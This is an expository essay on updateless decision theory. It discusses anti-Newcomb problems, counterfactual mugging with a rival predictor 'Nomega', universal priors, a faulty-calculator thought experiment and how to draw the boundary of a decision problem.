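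No single agent can collect both sums, though, because the first requires one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the second requires two-boxing there. The convention compares two agents with different priors and does not cover an agent that might meet either game. The commenter who proposed it acknowledged this limit, calling P(anti-Newcomb) = 1 an unrealistic model of the world and adding that a theory that solves the restricted problem may not be a good one for life in general. The critic replied that a bigger difficulty was that, on any reasonable prior, both games are so improbable that it is hard to see how to approximate the ratio of their probabilities.

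In the comments on *Newcomb II*, Nesov explains why people reason with such a convention. They assign high probability to the stated thought experiment and its relevant counterfactuals so that its implausibility doesn't distract from the problem. The agent then picks its policy knowing the rules and that the experiment is happening, but not which of the experiment's possibilities has occurred. In counterfactual mugging, the agent therefore considers both outcomes of the coin flip but not rival predictors.

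Nesov adds that the convention doesn't extend to related thought experiments, which causes trouble when one game's rules refer to another game. Suppose Omega asks what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. If the agent would choose there knowing only that Newcomb's problem is happening, it would one-box, and it couldn't take the reverse game into account. If it would choose knowing that the reverse game is the real one, it should obviously two-box. If it assumes neither game, Nesov says, the choice becomes "a competition between the tiny probabilities" of the two. The 2014 proposal uses the second of these assumptions without stating it. P(X) = 1 therefore doesn't quite determine the answer in anti-Newcomb, because one must also specify the agent's prior in the Newcomb's problem that Omega asks about.

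This didn't satisfy the author, who explained that *Newcomb II* was aimed at people who have decided that they are one-boxers and believe that this says something good about them in their actual lives. The convention doesn't defend that belief, because a lifelong disposition has to deal with whatever situations arise, and no one has stipulated which Omega the person will meet.

### What it means to lose

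Comparing two agents' earnings in the same game can leave it unclear which theory has lost. At p = 0.6, a UDT agent in anti-Newcomb leaves with $1,000, while a CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000. UDT has lost if losing means earning less than another agent in the same game, but not if it means choosing a policy with a lower expected payoff under the prior than another available policy. The policy that would have won here would have lost more in Newcomb's problem than it gained in anti-Newcomb, when both amounts are weighted by the prior.

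The same ambiguity affects another example from *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, which its proposer thought a better case against UDT. In a population of 99% UDT agents and 1% CDT agents, pairs of strangers play a one-off prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind of agent they have met. UDT agents cooperate because they expect the other player nearly always to make the same choice, while CDT agents defect. In the post's own version of the dilemma, both players get $200 if both cooperate and $100 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $300 while the other player gets nothing. With these payoffs, the UDT agents average $198, which is less than the CDT agents' $298 but more than the $100 the UDT agents would have averaged if they had all defected.

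A sensible choice can lose even when the game at hand has no mysterious predictor. The discussion includes two games called REWARD and PUNISHMENT. In REWARD, the agent may accept or decline $1,000. In PUNISHMENT, the agent pays a penalty of $1,000,000 if it would accept the money in REWARD. Whichever program does best in one game does worst in the other. If the agent can meet only one of them, accepting the $1,000 is the better policy only when REWARD is more than a thousand times as probable as PUNISHMENT. One reply concluded that there is "no strong notion of dominance among decision theories", meaning that none of them does at least as well as all the others in every scenario.

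Schwarz's review *On Functional Decision Theory* reaches a similar position from the other side. Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) say that agents who follow it end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on the environment, on what the agents care about and on how one measures success. He grants that an engineer could reasonably ask which kind of agent would earn most over its lifetime. But if someone wants to punish FDT agents and offers CDT agents better options, the engineer should build a CDT agent. The engineer needs to know how common such people are, and so needs something like p.

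In a later comment under the review, Schwarz prefers a different test, which compares the theories' results over many decision problems and ignores how an agent came to face them. This test doesn't need p when it is applied to boxes that Omega has already filled. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem whether the large box is full or empty, and the same is true in anti-Newcomb. But the test avoids the prior by leaving out how the agent's policy affected what was in the box, and supporters of UDT want to count that effect. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the better one. Without an independent reason to prefer one measure, people can correctly say that UDT "wins" by one and "loses" by the other, even when they are describing the same agent with the same money.

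### Problems that depend only on decisions

One way to try to define winning without weights is to exclude unfair games. In a universe where agents are paid for being CDT agents, payoffs don't measure how well agents choose, because a UDT agent that made all the same choices would get nothing. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. For example, it is fair to pay $10 to every agent that picks X, but unfair to pay only those that pick X because it comes earlier in the alphabet. Others call fair problems "decision-determined", a term that one LessWrong writer traces to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

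The restriction does exclude some supposed counterexamples. In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, KnaveOfAllTrades imagines a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a certain algorithm. Every algorithm fails in a world designed against it, so we can't use such worlds to judge which algorithm is best. The post's author agrees that no theory can be optimal for all problems, but hopes that one might be optimal for all decision-determined problems.

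That post also describes a "UDT anti-Newcomb problem", which is a different game despite its name. Omega fills the boxes by predicting what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. A UDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The author counts the game as decision-determined, since Omega fills the boxes the same way for every player. Manfred, a commenter, objects that a player running the simulated algorithm does control the boxes' contents. He concludes from such games that any algorithm must lose somewhere, because Omega can always design a game against it, so it is fruitless to demand one that never loses.

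The anti-Newcomb game with the 0.50025 threshold doesn't single out an algorithm in this way. Omega looks only at what the player would do in Newcomb's problem, so two agents with the same policy get the same money even if their algorithms differ. This game and Newcomb's problem are both fair by Yudkowsky's definition, yet no policy gets the highest payoff in both. A commenter on *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* writes that one can define a broad class of problems that a single algorithm handles optimally, for example if rewards depend only on choices or predictions of them. For this pair of games, that can be true only if the algorithm also receives a prior that weights the two games.

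UDT's critic in the 2014 discussion granted that UDT is provably optimal if the universe can read the agent's mind only by determining what it would do in hypothetical situations, and if the agent has correct priors over possible universes. Anti-Newcomb satisfies the first condition, so the optimality of one-boxing depends only on whether the agent's priors are correct.

A narrower restriction would exclude anti-Newcomb. Schwarz quotes one from the paper he reviewed, which allows the outcome to depend only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". In anti-Newcomb, the money depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. But if Omega tossed a coin in front of the agent to decide which of the two games to play, the coin and both games would make up one dilemma. The payoffs would be the same, and the agent's response to Newcomb's problem would still decide what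 it gets in anti-Newcomb. The only addition would be a stated value for p, and with a fair coin a UDT agent would take both boxes.

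## A predictor that rewards refusing to pay Omega

A LessWrong post uses a reverse version of counterfactual mugging to argue that a UDT agent might keep its $100. The post's author had gone back and forth about the mugging many times and still felt that handing over $100 for no real gain doesn't look like winning. Rather than reject UDT, the author questioned whether it really tells the agent to pay.

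The usual calculation has two scenarios, one where Omega's coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. The post adds a third, in which Omega doesn't exist and a second predictor, Nomega, makes no request but pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Anyone who would have paid Omega gets nothing.

| Scenario | Prior probability | Pay Omega after tails | Refuse Omega after tails |
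|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Expected utility | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

With this prior, the UDT agent refuses to pay. The post argues that meeting Omega shouldn't change the agent's mind. By then the agent knows that it isn't in Nomega's scenario, but it also knows that the coin came up tails, and paying after tails only loses money.

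The author was less sure about giving Omega and Nomega equal odds. Omega seemed more likely, but the author saw no way to make that impression rigorous and remarked that the mugging was starting to resemble Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that it is worth believing in God because the reward is infinite if God exists. A standard objection is that other gods might give rewards on other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Nomega is similar, but its rewards are finite.

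### The odds at which a UDT agent pays

Let p(O) be the prior probability of Omega's game, counting both sides of the coin, and p(N) the prior probability of Nomega. The policy of paying is worth 4,950 · p(O), and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000 · p(N). The agent pays only if

4,950 · p(O) > 10,000 · p(N),

which means that Omega must be about 2.02 times as probable as Nomega. If there are no other scenarios, p(O) has to be above 66.9%.

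The ratio rises in proportion to Nomega's reward. If Nomega pays R dollars, the agent needs p(O)/p(N) to exceed R/4,950.

| Nomega's reward | p(O)/p(N) must exceed |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.02 |
| $4,950 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 2.02 |
| $50,000 | 10.1 |
| $1,000,000 | 202 |

Nobody argued for any of these particular rewards. A Nomega that offers $10,000 is not an exact mirror image of Omega, which pays that sum only after heads and takes $100 after tails. If the agent is equally likely to face either predictor, updateless decision theory still recommends paying Omega when Nomega offers less than $4,950.

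The user Caspian had described much the same being years earlier, in a comment under Nesov's post *The counterfactual anti-mugging*. In Caspian's second version, the agent has a magic box with a number p written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, and the agent can commit beforehand. A participant in the thread calculated that the agent should commit to paying if p is below 9/29, or about 31%, but that calculation treats $100 as a tenth of $10,000 rather than a hundredth. The correct threshold is 4,950/14,950, or about 33.1%.

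The box removes most of the controversy, because an updating agent that can bind itself before opening it would make the same calculation. The scenario in the post has no box and no stated value for p.

Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty with Caspian's game. He said he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega asked what he would do knowing about No-mega, not what he would do without that knowledge. For a UDT agent, the outcome depends on whether its prior includes No-mega. If it does, the agent has taken No-mega into account before observing anything, so it can refuse to pay Omega even though it never sees evidence of No-mega. An agent whose prior leaves No-mega out will pay Omega, and will get nothing if No-mega turns out to exist.

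### Whether meeting Omega counts against Nomega

Several people replied that Omega has actually appeared in front of the agent, while Nomega hasn't. Omega's request is impossible in Nomega's scenario, so an agent that conditions on the request does give Nomega probability zero. But Omega makes the request only after tails, so the agent must also give heads probability zero. To get the answer "pay", the agent has to use the request to rule out Nomega but not to rule out heads.

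| What the agent conditions on | Omega, heads | Omega, tails | Nomega | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Omega is running the game | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega is running the game, and the coin fell tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | −$100 | $0 |

*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* makes this point without the numbers, and a commenter posed the same dilemma under Nesov's post. UDT as defined uses the top row. There may be good reasons to use the middle row, but the agent's having seen Omega can't be one of them, because the agent has seen the coin land tails just as clearly.

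The commenter who described the red and green buttons also tried to reach the middle row without updating. The commenter argued, by analogy with the green sign, that an agent that has met Omega would have a lot of influence over Omega and hardly any over Nomega. The analogy fails because the button problem satisfies the separation condition and this problem doesn't. Nomega pays according to how the agent would answer Omega's request, so that answer determines the outcome in Nomega's scenario as fully as it does after heads. The post's author made this point in reply.

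Someone else proposed a broader policy of cooperating with whatever beings the agent has good reason to think exist. An agent following this policy would pay Omega on request, and Nomega looks at whether the agent would do that. The policy therefore fails to please Nomega when Nomega exists, though it may sound as if it would please whichever of the two exists. It earns $2,475 under the post's prior, like any other policy that pays.

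In the thread on *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, one participant argued that "I see Omega" must be more probable than "I see Omega, and also Nomega is watching", so Omega should dominate the decision. The inequality is right, since adding a condition can never make a claim more probable. But the post's Nomega exists in a world without Omega, and the inequality doesn't apply to two scenarios that exclude each other. A participant in the same thread had assumed that an answer to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists, but withdrew this after seeing that a prediction of the answer can matter in worlds without Omega.

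### Whether Nomega needs a more complicated world

A better reason to discount Nomega would be that it was less probable from the start. The universal prior might supply one. To define it, choose a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The weight of a scenario s is roughly the chance that the machine produces it, as Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains for strings of bits:

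p(s) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The sum runs over the minimal programs q that make U produce s, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. A program is minimal if no shorter opening part of it also makes U produce s. A scenario gets more weight if it has shorter programs or more of them.

The commenter with the buttons used this prior to argue against Nomega. Suppose that Omega and Nomega each take 1,000 bits to describe. Nomega could have chosen to reason about the agent's behaviour in any world, so a full description of Nomega's scenario must also specify the world with Omega, which takes another 1,000 bits. Omega's scenario then has a weight of 2^(−1000), and Nomega's has a weight of 2^(−2000). The commenter allowed that Nomega might be interested in Omega by definition, which would require fewer extra bits, and later used a figure of 100.

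All these numbers are illustrative, but the agent doesn't need much. If Nomega's weight is half of Omega's, which is what one extra bit gives, the agent compares 4,950 with 5,000 and still narrowly refuses. Two extra bits are enough to make it pay. With 100, Nomega would have to offer more than 6 × 10³³ dollars to change the verdict. (A few dozen bits more can name a prize far larger than that, so an agent whose utility has no upper limit isn't safe even then.)

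The argument therefore depends on whether Nomega's program really is longer. The post's author objected that Nomega needn't simulate the meeting with Omega, since one can often predict a program's output without running it. This doesn't help, because the universal prior depends on the length of a description, not on how much computation it takes to carry out. Nomega's rule must still mention Omega's request somehow.

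After heads, Omega's program must also predict how the agent would have answered a request for money, and it pays if the agent would have agreed. Nomega's program makes the same prediction but pays if the agent would have refused. Omega's program has to toss the coin too and, after tails, collect the money. Nomega's can leave both out, though it may need extra code to describe a game that nobody in its world is playing. It isn't obvious which program is shorter. The claim that Nomega contains all of Omega and more seems to depend on Nomega having to include a working Omega, but Nomega only needs the agent's answer to a request.

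The agent also has to consider all the worlds that reward paying and all those that reward refusing, rather than compare just two programs. A defender of paying Omega would have to multiply each world's weight by its stakes and show that the total is larger for the worlds that reward paying. Nobody in these discussions attempted that calculation.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. By the invariance theorem, switching from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines and not on the thing described. Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because if one fixes a particular sequence first and then chooses the machines, the ratio between the probabilities the machines assign to it "can be literally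 anything". Omega and Nomega are particular scenarios of this kind, and the agent cares about the ratio of their weights.

It is easy to build a universal prior that makes the agent pay, or one that makes it refuse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that mixing a universal prior with any computable environment gives another universal prior. Their environments respond only to the agent's actions, but the same construction works for programs that consult its policy. If we halve all the weights in any universal prior and assign the other probability one half to Nomega, refusing is worth at least $5,000 and paying less than $2,475, so the agent refuses. If we assign that half to Omega's game instead, paying is worth at least $2,475, and the agent pays unless the original prior gave Nomega nearly 50%.

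A machine that gives Nomega a prior probability of about one half is contrived, and a defender of the universal prior will want to exclude it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program on some reference machine can simulate the chosen one, but points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. How much that choice matters here depends on how many more bits it takes to describe Nomega than Omega. If the difference is 100 bits, most machines that anyone would propose in good faith will probably assign Nomega a lower probability. If it is two or three bits, ordinary differences between programming languages could reverse the order.

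For prediction, Neth describes a better answer, the "convergence reply", which is that different universal priors come to agree as they take in more data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that putting existing scientific knowledge in front of a short sequence largely fixes the problem. Both suggestions rely on conditioning, so a UDT agent can't use them. Its observations may bring two priors into agreement about what will happen next, but UDT uses the weight Nomega had before any observation, and the two priors can disagree about that weight forever. Neth doubts that the convergence reply is fully available even to updating agents, because no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly and the computable approximations to it don't always converge.

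Philosophers have tried a similar approach to Pascal's Wager. Lycan and Schlesinger hoped to choose among the many possible gods as scientists choose among theories that fit the same data. *Betting on God* (1999) argues that their strategy fails and that appealing to simplicity won't help, though it offers another solution. Duncan, in a chapter of the book *Pascal's Wager*, considers a version with large but finite rewards, where the best choice depends on the relative probabilities of the gods. He grants that a god who favours religious sceptics is unlikely. But he thinks we can't say that the traditional god, who saves only believers, is any more likely, because he finds such exclusiveness morally implausible. That moral reason doesn't apply to Omega, who isn't supposed to be good, but a similar argument does, since finding Nomega improbable doesn't help without some reason to think Omega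 is more probable.

### Whether the argument proves too much

One commenter thought that the post must contain a mistake because its method could be used against any answer. Nomega could instead pay $50,000 to agents that do pay Omega, or reward either defection or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If anyone may add such beings, UDT has no answer to any standard thought experiment, so the commenter concluded that it is reasonable not to allow them.

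The premise is correct. If the $50,000 being is as probable as the post's Nomega, paying beats refusing at any value of p(O). That damages the post's conclusion, since the post gives no reason for including one of these beings and not the other. Participants in *The counterfactual anti-mugging* had already suggested Metanomega, who pays only those who would pay Omega. If its reward is also $10,000 and its probability is p(K), the agent pays when

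4,950 · p(O) > 10,000 · [p(N) − p(K)].

If Nomega and Metanomega balance exactly, the agent pays Omega, however improbable Omega is. As with the coloured cards, we then need a reason why the two should balance.

But an argument proves too much only if it proves something false, and UDT's verdict does depend on the prior. Adding scenarios to the prior can also change what an updating agent does. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts from a universal prior over computable environments, updates on what it sees, and maximizes expected future reward. They show that for any computable policy, even a bad one, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it for as long as it expects the policy to bring more than some tiny reward ε.

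Their proof uses a threat. One environment behaves exactly as the original universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior puts nearly all its weight on this environment. While AIXI complies, the threatening environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and nothing AIXI sees can lower it, because the original prior makes the same predictions. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, and AIXI complies.

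Like the threat of the God who dislikes apple-eating, this threat works on an updating agent only because no observation rules it out. Nomega's threat would work on a UDT agent even if an observation did rule it out. But in both cases, the fact that some prior gives a strange result doesn't show that the calculation is mistaken.

The post's author replied that counterfactual mugging is a special case. In Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma, worrying about a random god is a wager that one can ignore. In the mugging, the author argued, paying is itself a wager on a god, so one should ignore that too and keep the money. The commenter answered that expected utility compares the two policies without treating keeping the money as the default when the calculation is unclear.

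That answer is right about expected utility, but the author had noticed a real difference. An agent that ignores every scenario it has ruled out can still one-box in Newcomb's problem, as the updating one-boxer does, but it has no reason to pay Omega. Someone who dismisses Nomega because it is absent has to explain why the calculation should still include the case where Omega's coin landed heads, which is equally absent.

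### What a stipulation can settle

The explanation might be that the thought experiment is defined that way. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one participant says that thought experiments are tests of particular features of a decision theory, not natural questions about how useful the theory is. On this view, it doesn't matter if the universal prior favours anti-muggers over muggers, because one would then change the thought experiment until the anti-muggers stopped interfering.

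A similar comment under the post compares Nomega to a refrigerator that falls from the sky onto the experimental apparatus. An agent that follows CDT would have to allow for such accidents in real life, but nobody includes them when asking what that agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The comparison is a fair defence of leaving Nomega out of the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that a UDT agent would be right to ignore Nomega outside it.

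The participant in the thread suggested that Omega has, by stipulation, the power to make the agent certain of the situation it describes. The original poster replied that Omega can do this only after the agent meets it, and UDT doesn't revise its policy in response to a meeting. The stipulation therefore has to be about the prior itself, as in the convention P(X) = 1.

One commenter under the post acknowledged that the state of knowledge behind the $4,950, in which the agent forgets the coin but remembers Omega, is artificial. Since UDT aims to forget everything, the commenter saw no reason in principle to forget one and remember the other, except that doing so produces a solvable problem. The commenter added that an agent should refuse to pay when it knows a Nomega is operating. A policy can include that exception, but the exception doesn't help with the post's Nomega, which looks at how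 the agent answers when it has seen only Omega.

Much of the disagreement came from people answering different questions. A UDT agent should pay in the idealised mugging, and the post gives no reason to doubt that. But if Omega approached a UDT agent with a broad prior, the agent's choice would depend on weights that nobody has worked out. The person who started the thread doubted that UDT is useful because they thought we don't know nearly enough to say which policy it would choose for a given prior. That seems too pessimistic about problems that satisfy the separation condition, but it is fair here.

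With a broad prior, the agent would also have a more ordinary worry than Nomega. In most worlds where a stranger tells this story and asks for $100, the stranger is presumably lying. If p(F) is the prior probability of a fraud whom the agent can't tell apart from Omega, the agent pays only if

4,950 · p(O) > 10,000 · p(N) + 100 · p(F).

Even without Nomega, 50 frauds for every real Omega would be enough to make the agent refuse to pay. But if Omega can do something that no fraud can imitate, the agent can avoid paying frauds by adopting the policy of paying only after that demonstration. This policy doesn't help with Nomega, because Nomega's reward depends on how the agent would answer the real Omega.

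## A faulty calculator and an urn: which facts may be held fixed

To calculate that paying Omega is worth $4,950, an agent has to use the fact that it has met Omega but ignore the fact that the coin fell tails. A 2011 LessWrong post about an unreliable calculator led to an argument over when an agent may treat one observation as settled and another as open. The calculator problem has no rival predictor, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the agent handles what it has seen.

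### The answer on the other test sheet

The agent is taking a test that asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated to work out by hand. The agent has no reason beforehand to expect one answer more than the other. It types the formula into an old calculator, which gives the right parity 99% of the time and errs at random. The display shows "even", so the agent writes "even" on its sheet.

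Omega then appears and asks the agent to consider the counterfactual in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula on the same occasion. The agent has to decide what final answer Omega will write on the test sheet in that counterfactual, regardless of what the agent's counterpart would have written.

Before the agent looks at the display, there are four possibilities.

| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
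|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Omega's answer matters only in the right-hand column. "Odd" is correct there with probability 0.495 and "even" with probability 0.005, so a UDT agent tells Omega to write "odd". If a correct answer earns 100 points and the agent writes "even" on its own sheet whatever it tells Omega, this policy has an expected score of 99 points, compared with 50 for telling Omega to write "even".

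Another agent might reason that Q is the same formula in the counterfactual, so it has the same parity. Having seen the display, this agent is 99% sure that Q is even. It concludes that the calculator in the counterfactual almost certainly made an error and tells Omega to write "even".

The agent is right that Q has the same parity in both places, but its 99% confidence came from a display that shows something else in the counterfactual. Somebody looking at "odd" there would have equally good grounds for being 99% sure that Q is odd. The agent that writes "even" also differs slightly from the updating agent of the earlier cases, because it uses its observation to judge the parity of Q but ignores that observation when working out what is at stake. An agent that conditioned fully on seeing "even" would give every "odd" display probability zero and wouldn't care what Omega wrote there.

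The UDT answer still depends on a prior, in this case the prior for Q. If the agent had thought before using the calculator that Q was even with probability e, "odd" would be the better answer for Omega to write when

0.99 · (1 − e) > 0.01 · e,

which means that e is below 99%. An agent that was surer than that from the start would tell Omega to write "even", as would its counterpart after seeing "odd".

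The post's author accepted the updateless answer but didn't think it explained the mistake. Someone who looks at a calculator does, in a clear sense, come to know the result. The author wanted to understand why this observational knowledge works in the agent's own possible worlds but fails in the counterfactual, while logical knowledge, gained by thinking a problem through, seems to apply in both. The author didn't think the intuition was explained by saying that seeing "even" only tells the agent how to bet. The author also asked whether logical knowledge might fail in some counterfactuals too.

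The problem is fair for an updateless theory by the standard in *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. That standard allows the payoff to depend on the agent's behaviour given any kind of sense input. For a version of timeless decision theory that updates, the payoff may depend only on behaviour given the input the agent actually received.

### How Omega chooses whom to visit

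One commenter thought that the two instructions to Omega were equally good. On the commenter's reading, Omega visits a possible world at random, and the calculator there has a 99% chance of being right, whichever world it is. The agent can therefore have a policy that Omega copies that calculator's display onto the sheets in the other worlds. The agent can choose this policy before anyone switches on the calculator, so the 99% doesn't come from having seen "even".

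Suppose a hundred copies of the agent take the same test in separate rooms, and the calculator is right in 99 rooms and wrong in one. If Omega leaves the sheets alone, 99 answers are correct. If Omega picks a room at random and copies its calculator's answer onto every sheet, there is a 99% chance that all hundred answers are correct and a 1% chance that none are, so the average is still 99. The commenter compared this to an urn with 99 white balls and one black, where a player who prefers white may draw a ball and turn all the others the same colour.

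The post's author replied that the calculator in the world Omega visits shows "even" by stipulation. If Omega only visits a room that shows "even", the visit gives no information about Q, because at least one room shows "even" whether Q is even or odd. Copying "even" onto the other sheets corrects one answer if Q is even and makes 99 correct answers wrong if Q is odd, so the average number of correct answers falls to 50, as in the original calculation. The commenter had already agreed that on this assumption "even" would have a 50% chance of being right.

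So each of them had the right number for a different game. The author objected that the commenter's formula left out the probability of Omega appearing on either side, and the commenter replied that the factors for the calculator's accuracy already accounted for it. They do if Omega's visits are random, since the chance of Omega finding a correct display is then the share of displays that are correct. But a reader couldn't tell from the formula that the visits were random.

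The verdict reverses if we change Omega's rule further so that Omega visits a random room but lets the agent dictate the answer on only one sheet from a room with the opposite display.

| Omega's rule | Correct sheets if they stay as they are | Correct sheets if Omega copies the display it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a room showing "even", rewrites every "odd" sheet | 99 | 50 |
| Visits a random room, rewrites every sheet with the opposite answer | 99 | 99 |
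| Visits a random room, rewrites one sheet with the opposite answer | 99 | 99.98 |

Under the last rule, copying has a 99% chance of correcting the one wrong sheet and a 1% chance of spoiling a right one, so an agent that sees "even" should tell Omega to write "even". The agent sees the same display under all three rules, and Omega makes a similar request. To choose between "even" and "odd", the agent needs to know where else Omega might have gone and how many sheets its answer would have changed.

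This supports the author's demand that the model include Omega's appearances. It also counts against leaving them to the reader, because the post describes what Omega does after "even" but not what it would have done after "odd". The author's reading is the natural one for a story about a single test, with no other rooms. In the version with rooms, though, the commenter was right that correct conditional probabilities cause no trouble. An agent that cares about all hundred sheets and knows it is in the room Omega visited can update on both facts, count the sheets its answer would change for each parity, and reach the same verdicts as UDT.

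### A boundary event

They then argued about how much of the world such a model must include. The commenter said that for an ideal updateless agent, no observation is fixed and every memory is part of the input to its policy. The author agreed that this was strictly true but pointed out that it would make thought experiments impossible, because the reply to any problem would be that one must first compute expected utility over all possible problems.

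The author proposed that anyone who applies UDT in real life has to stipulate a "boundary event" that contains all the relevant possibilities, and compute expected utility over that event alone. In the calculator problem, the event would contain all four cells of the table. The rules of the test and the reliability of the calculator are the same throughout the event, while the parity of Q and the display vary.

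The commenter accepted this and added that one must update normally on everything one holds fixed. To show what happens otherwise, they described an urn that is equally likely to hold either 90% red balls and 10% blue or 90% blue and 10% red. The agent has drawn a red ball and put it back. The agent may now draw again, which pays 1 if the second ball matches the first and costs 2 if it doesn't.

The probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the second draw is worth 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.46. But suppose the agent concludes that red is the colour that pays because the first ball was red, then refuses to update on that ball when predicting the second. It gives red and blue a probability of one half each and values the draw at 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so it would turn down a good bet if it could decline without penalty.

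The full set of possibilities shows where the sum goes wrong.

| First ball | Second ball | Prior probability | Payoff for a match | Payoff if red always pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | Blue | 0.09 | −2 | −2 |
| Blue | Red | 0.09 | −2 | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | 0.41 | 1 | −2 |
| Expected value | | | 0.46 | −0.50 |

The agent used the red ball to fix the payoffs but not the probabilities. It therefore counts two blue balls as a loss of 2, when under the real rules they would match and win 1. It can avoid the error by updating on the first ball for both the probabilities and the payoffs, or by treating that ball's colour as unknown for both and counting any match as a win. Either way, the draw is worth 0.46. The agent that wrote "even" on the counterfactual test sheet made the opposite mistake, since it used its observation for the probabilities but not for the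 stakes.

The post's author put off working through the urn example and replied that an agent goes wrong when it controls something and "updates it away". The author added that "not updating never leads to errors", but that holding fixed something that isn't fixed can. This is compatible with the commenter's example, because an agent that really doesn't update on the first ball can't know that red is the paying colour. Both were describing the same mistake in different ways, as the commenter more or less acknowledged.

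### What can safely go outside the boundary

The commenter also tried to say which facts an agent may hold fixed. Dai's program takes all the agent's memories and observations as input. The commenter split this input into a part that is the same every time anyone runs the program and a part that varies. An agent can update on the constant part and build it into its own code, because the program never receives any other value for it. The agent can also update on a varying fact if its decision has no consequences wherever that fact is false, though the commenter thought this more dangerous. The separation condition guarantees that anything the agent observes meets this requirement.

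A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows what can go wrong when an agent updates on a fact that fails this test. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Assume Bob knows her policy. If Alice holds a Low card and thinks only about that card, she should show it, because Bob then says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob knows that any hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever her card is High, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half, and she loses 25 cents.

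Alice can treat the rules and the make-up of the deck as fixed, but not her card, even while she is looking at it, because what she does with a Low card affects what Bob infers when she has a High one.

The commenter also offered a general test, under which an agent may update on a fact if doing so gives the same answers as an updateless analysis that leaves the fact open. This correctly defines a safe update, but it is not much use as a procedure, because the agent has to complete the updateless analysis to learn that it could have updated instead.

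The same difficulty affects the boundary. Let B be the boundary event, and compare two policies a and b. The difference in their expected utility is

p(B) · D(B) + p(not B) · D(not B),

where D(B) is the average advantage of a over b inside the boundary and D(not B) is the average advantage outside it. An agent that looks only inside B chooses by the sign of D(B). This gives the right choice if D(not B) is zero, if it has the same sign, or if the outside term is too small to outweigh the inside one. In the mugging with equal odds of Omega and Nomega, a boundary around Omega's game leaves out the term that makes the agent refuse.

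The boundary makes the calculation finite, and without one nobody could work out what UDT recommends for anything. But whoever chooses the boundary is judging that the scenarios left out, taken together, wouldn't change the answer. The author builds that judgement into the definition with the phrase "all relevant possibilities" but doesn't explain how to make it. The judgement is easy in normal problems, but in the mugging it is the point in dispute, so a boundary that excludes Nomega can't be a reason for excluding it.

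The usual way of writing down a game also hides facts that are being held fixed. A game in normal form lists a payoff for each combination of strategies. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this in effect gives each player a single decision that doesn't depend on any observations. But whoever wrote the table chose its rows and columns, and the players no longer have a policy about whatever that person took for granted in choosing them. The table can therefore leave out part of an updateless problem even though it looks like a complete statement of one.

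### Small worlds and surprises

Decision theorists recognized the need for a boundary long before UDT. Leonard Savage, who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, restricted it to what he called small worlds. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage used. One can always look before one leaps in a small world, but a large world has some bridges that one can't cross before coming to them.

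Ordinary expected utility theory can work with a small model to some extent. Grouping many detailed possibilities into a few coarse outcomes doesn't change the result, provided that each coarse outcome gets the weighted average utility of its details. A UDT agent can group possibilities too, but it needs a separate average for each policy wherever a predictor might respond to that policy. It also has to plan every decision in advance, including decisions it will never be in a position to make. *Embedded Agency* therefore says that UDT "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations".

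*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent could have worked out a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it couldn't, or didn't, write an entry in its policy. If the faulty calculator displayed an error code the agent had never heard of instead of "even" or "odd", that observation would be unplanned, and a boundary drawn around the four cells of the table would exclude it.

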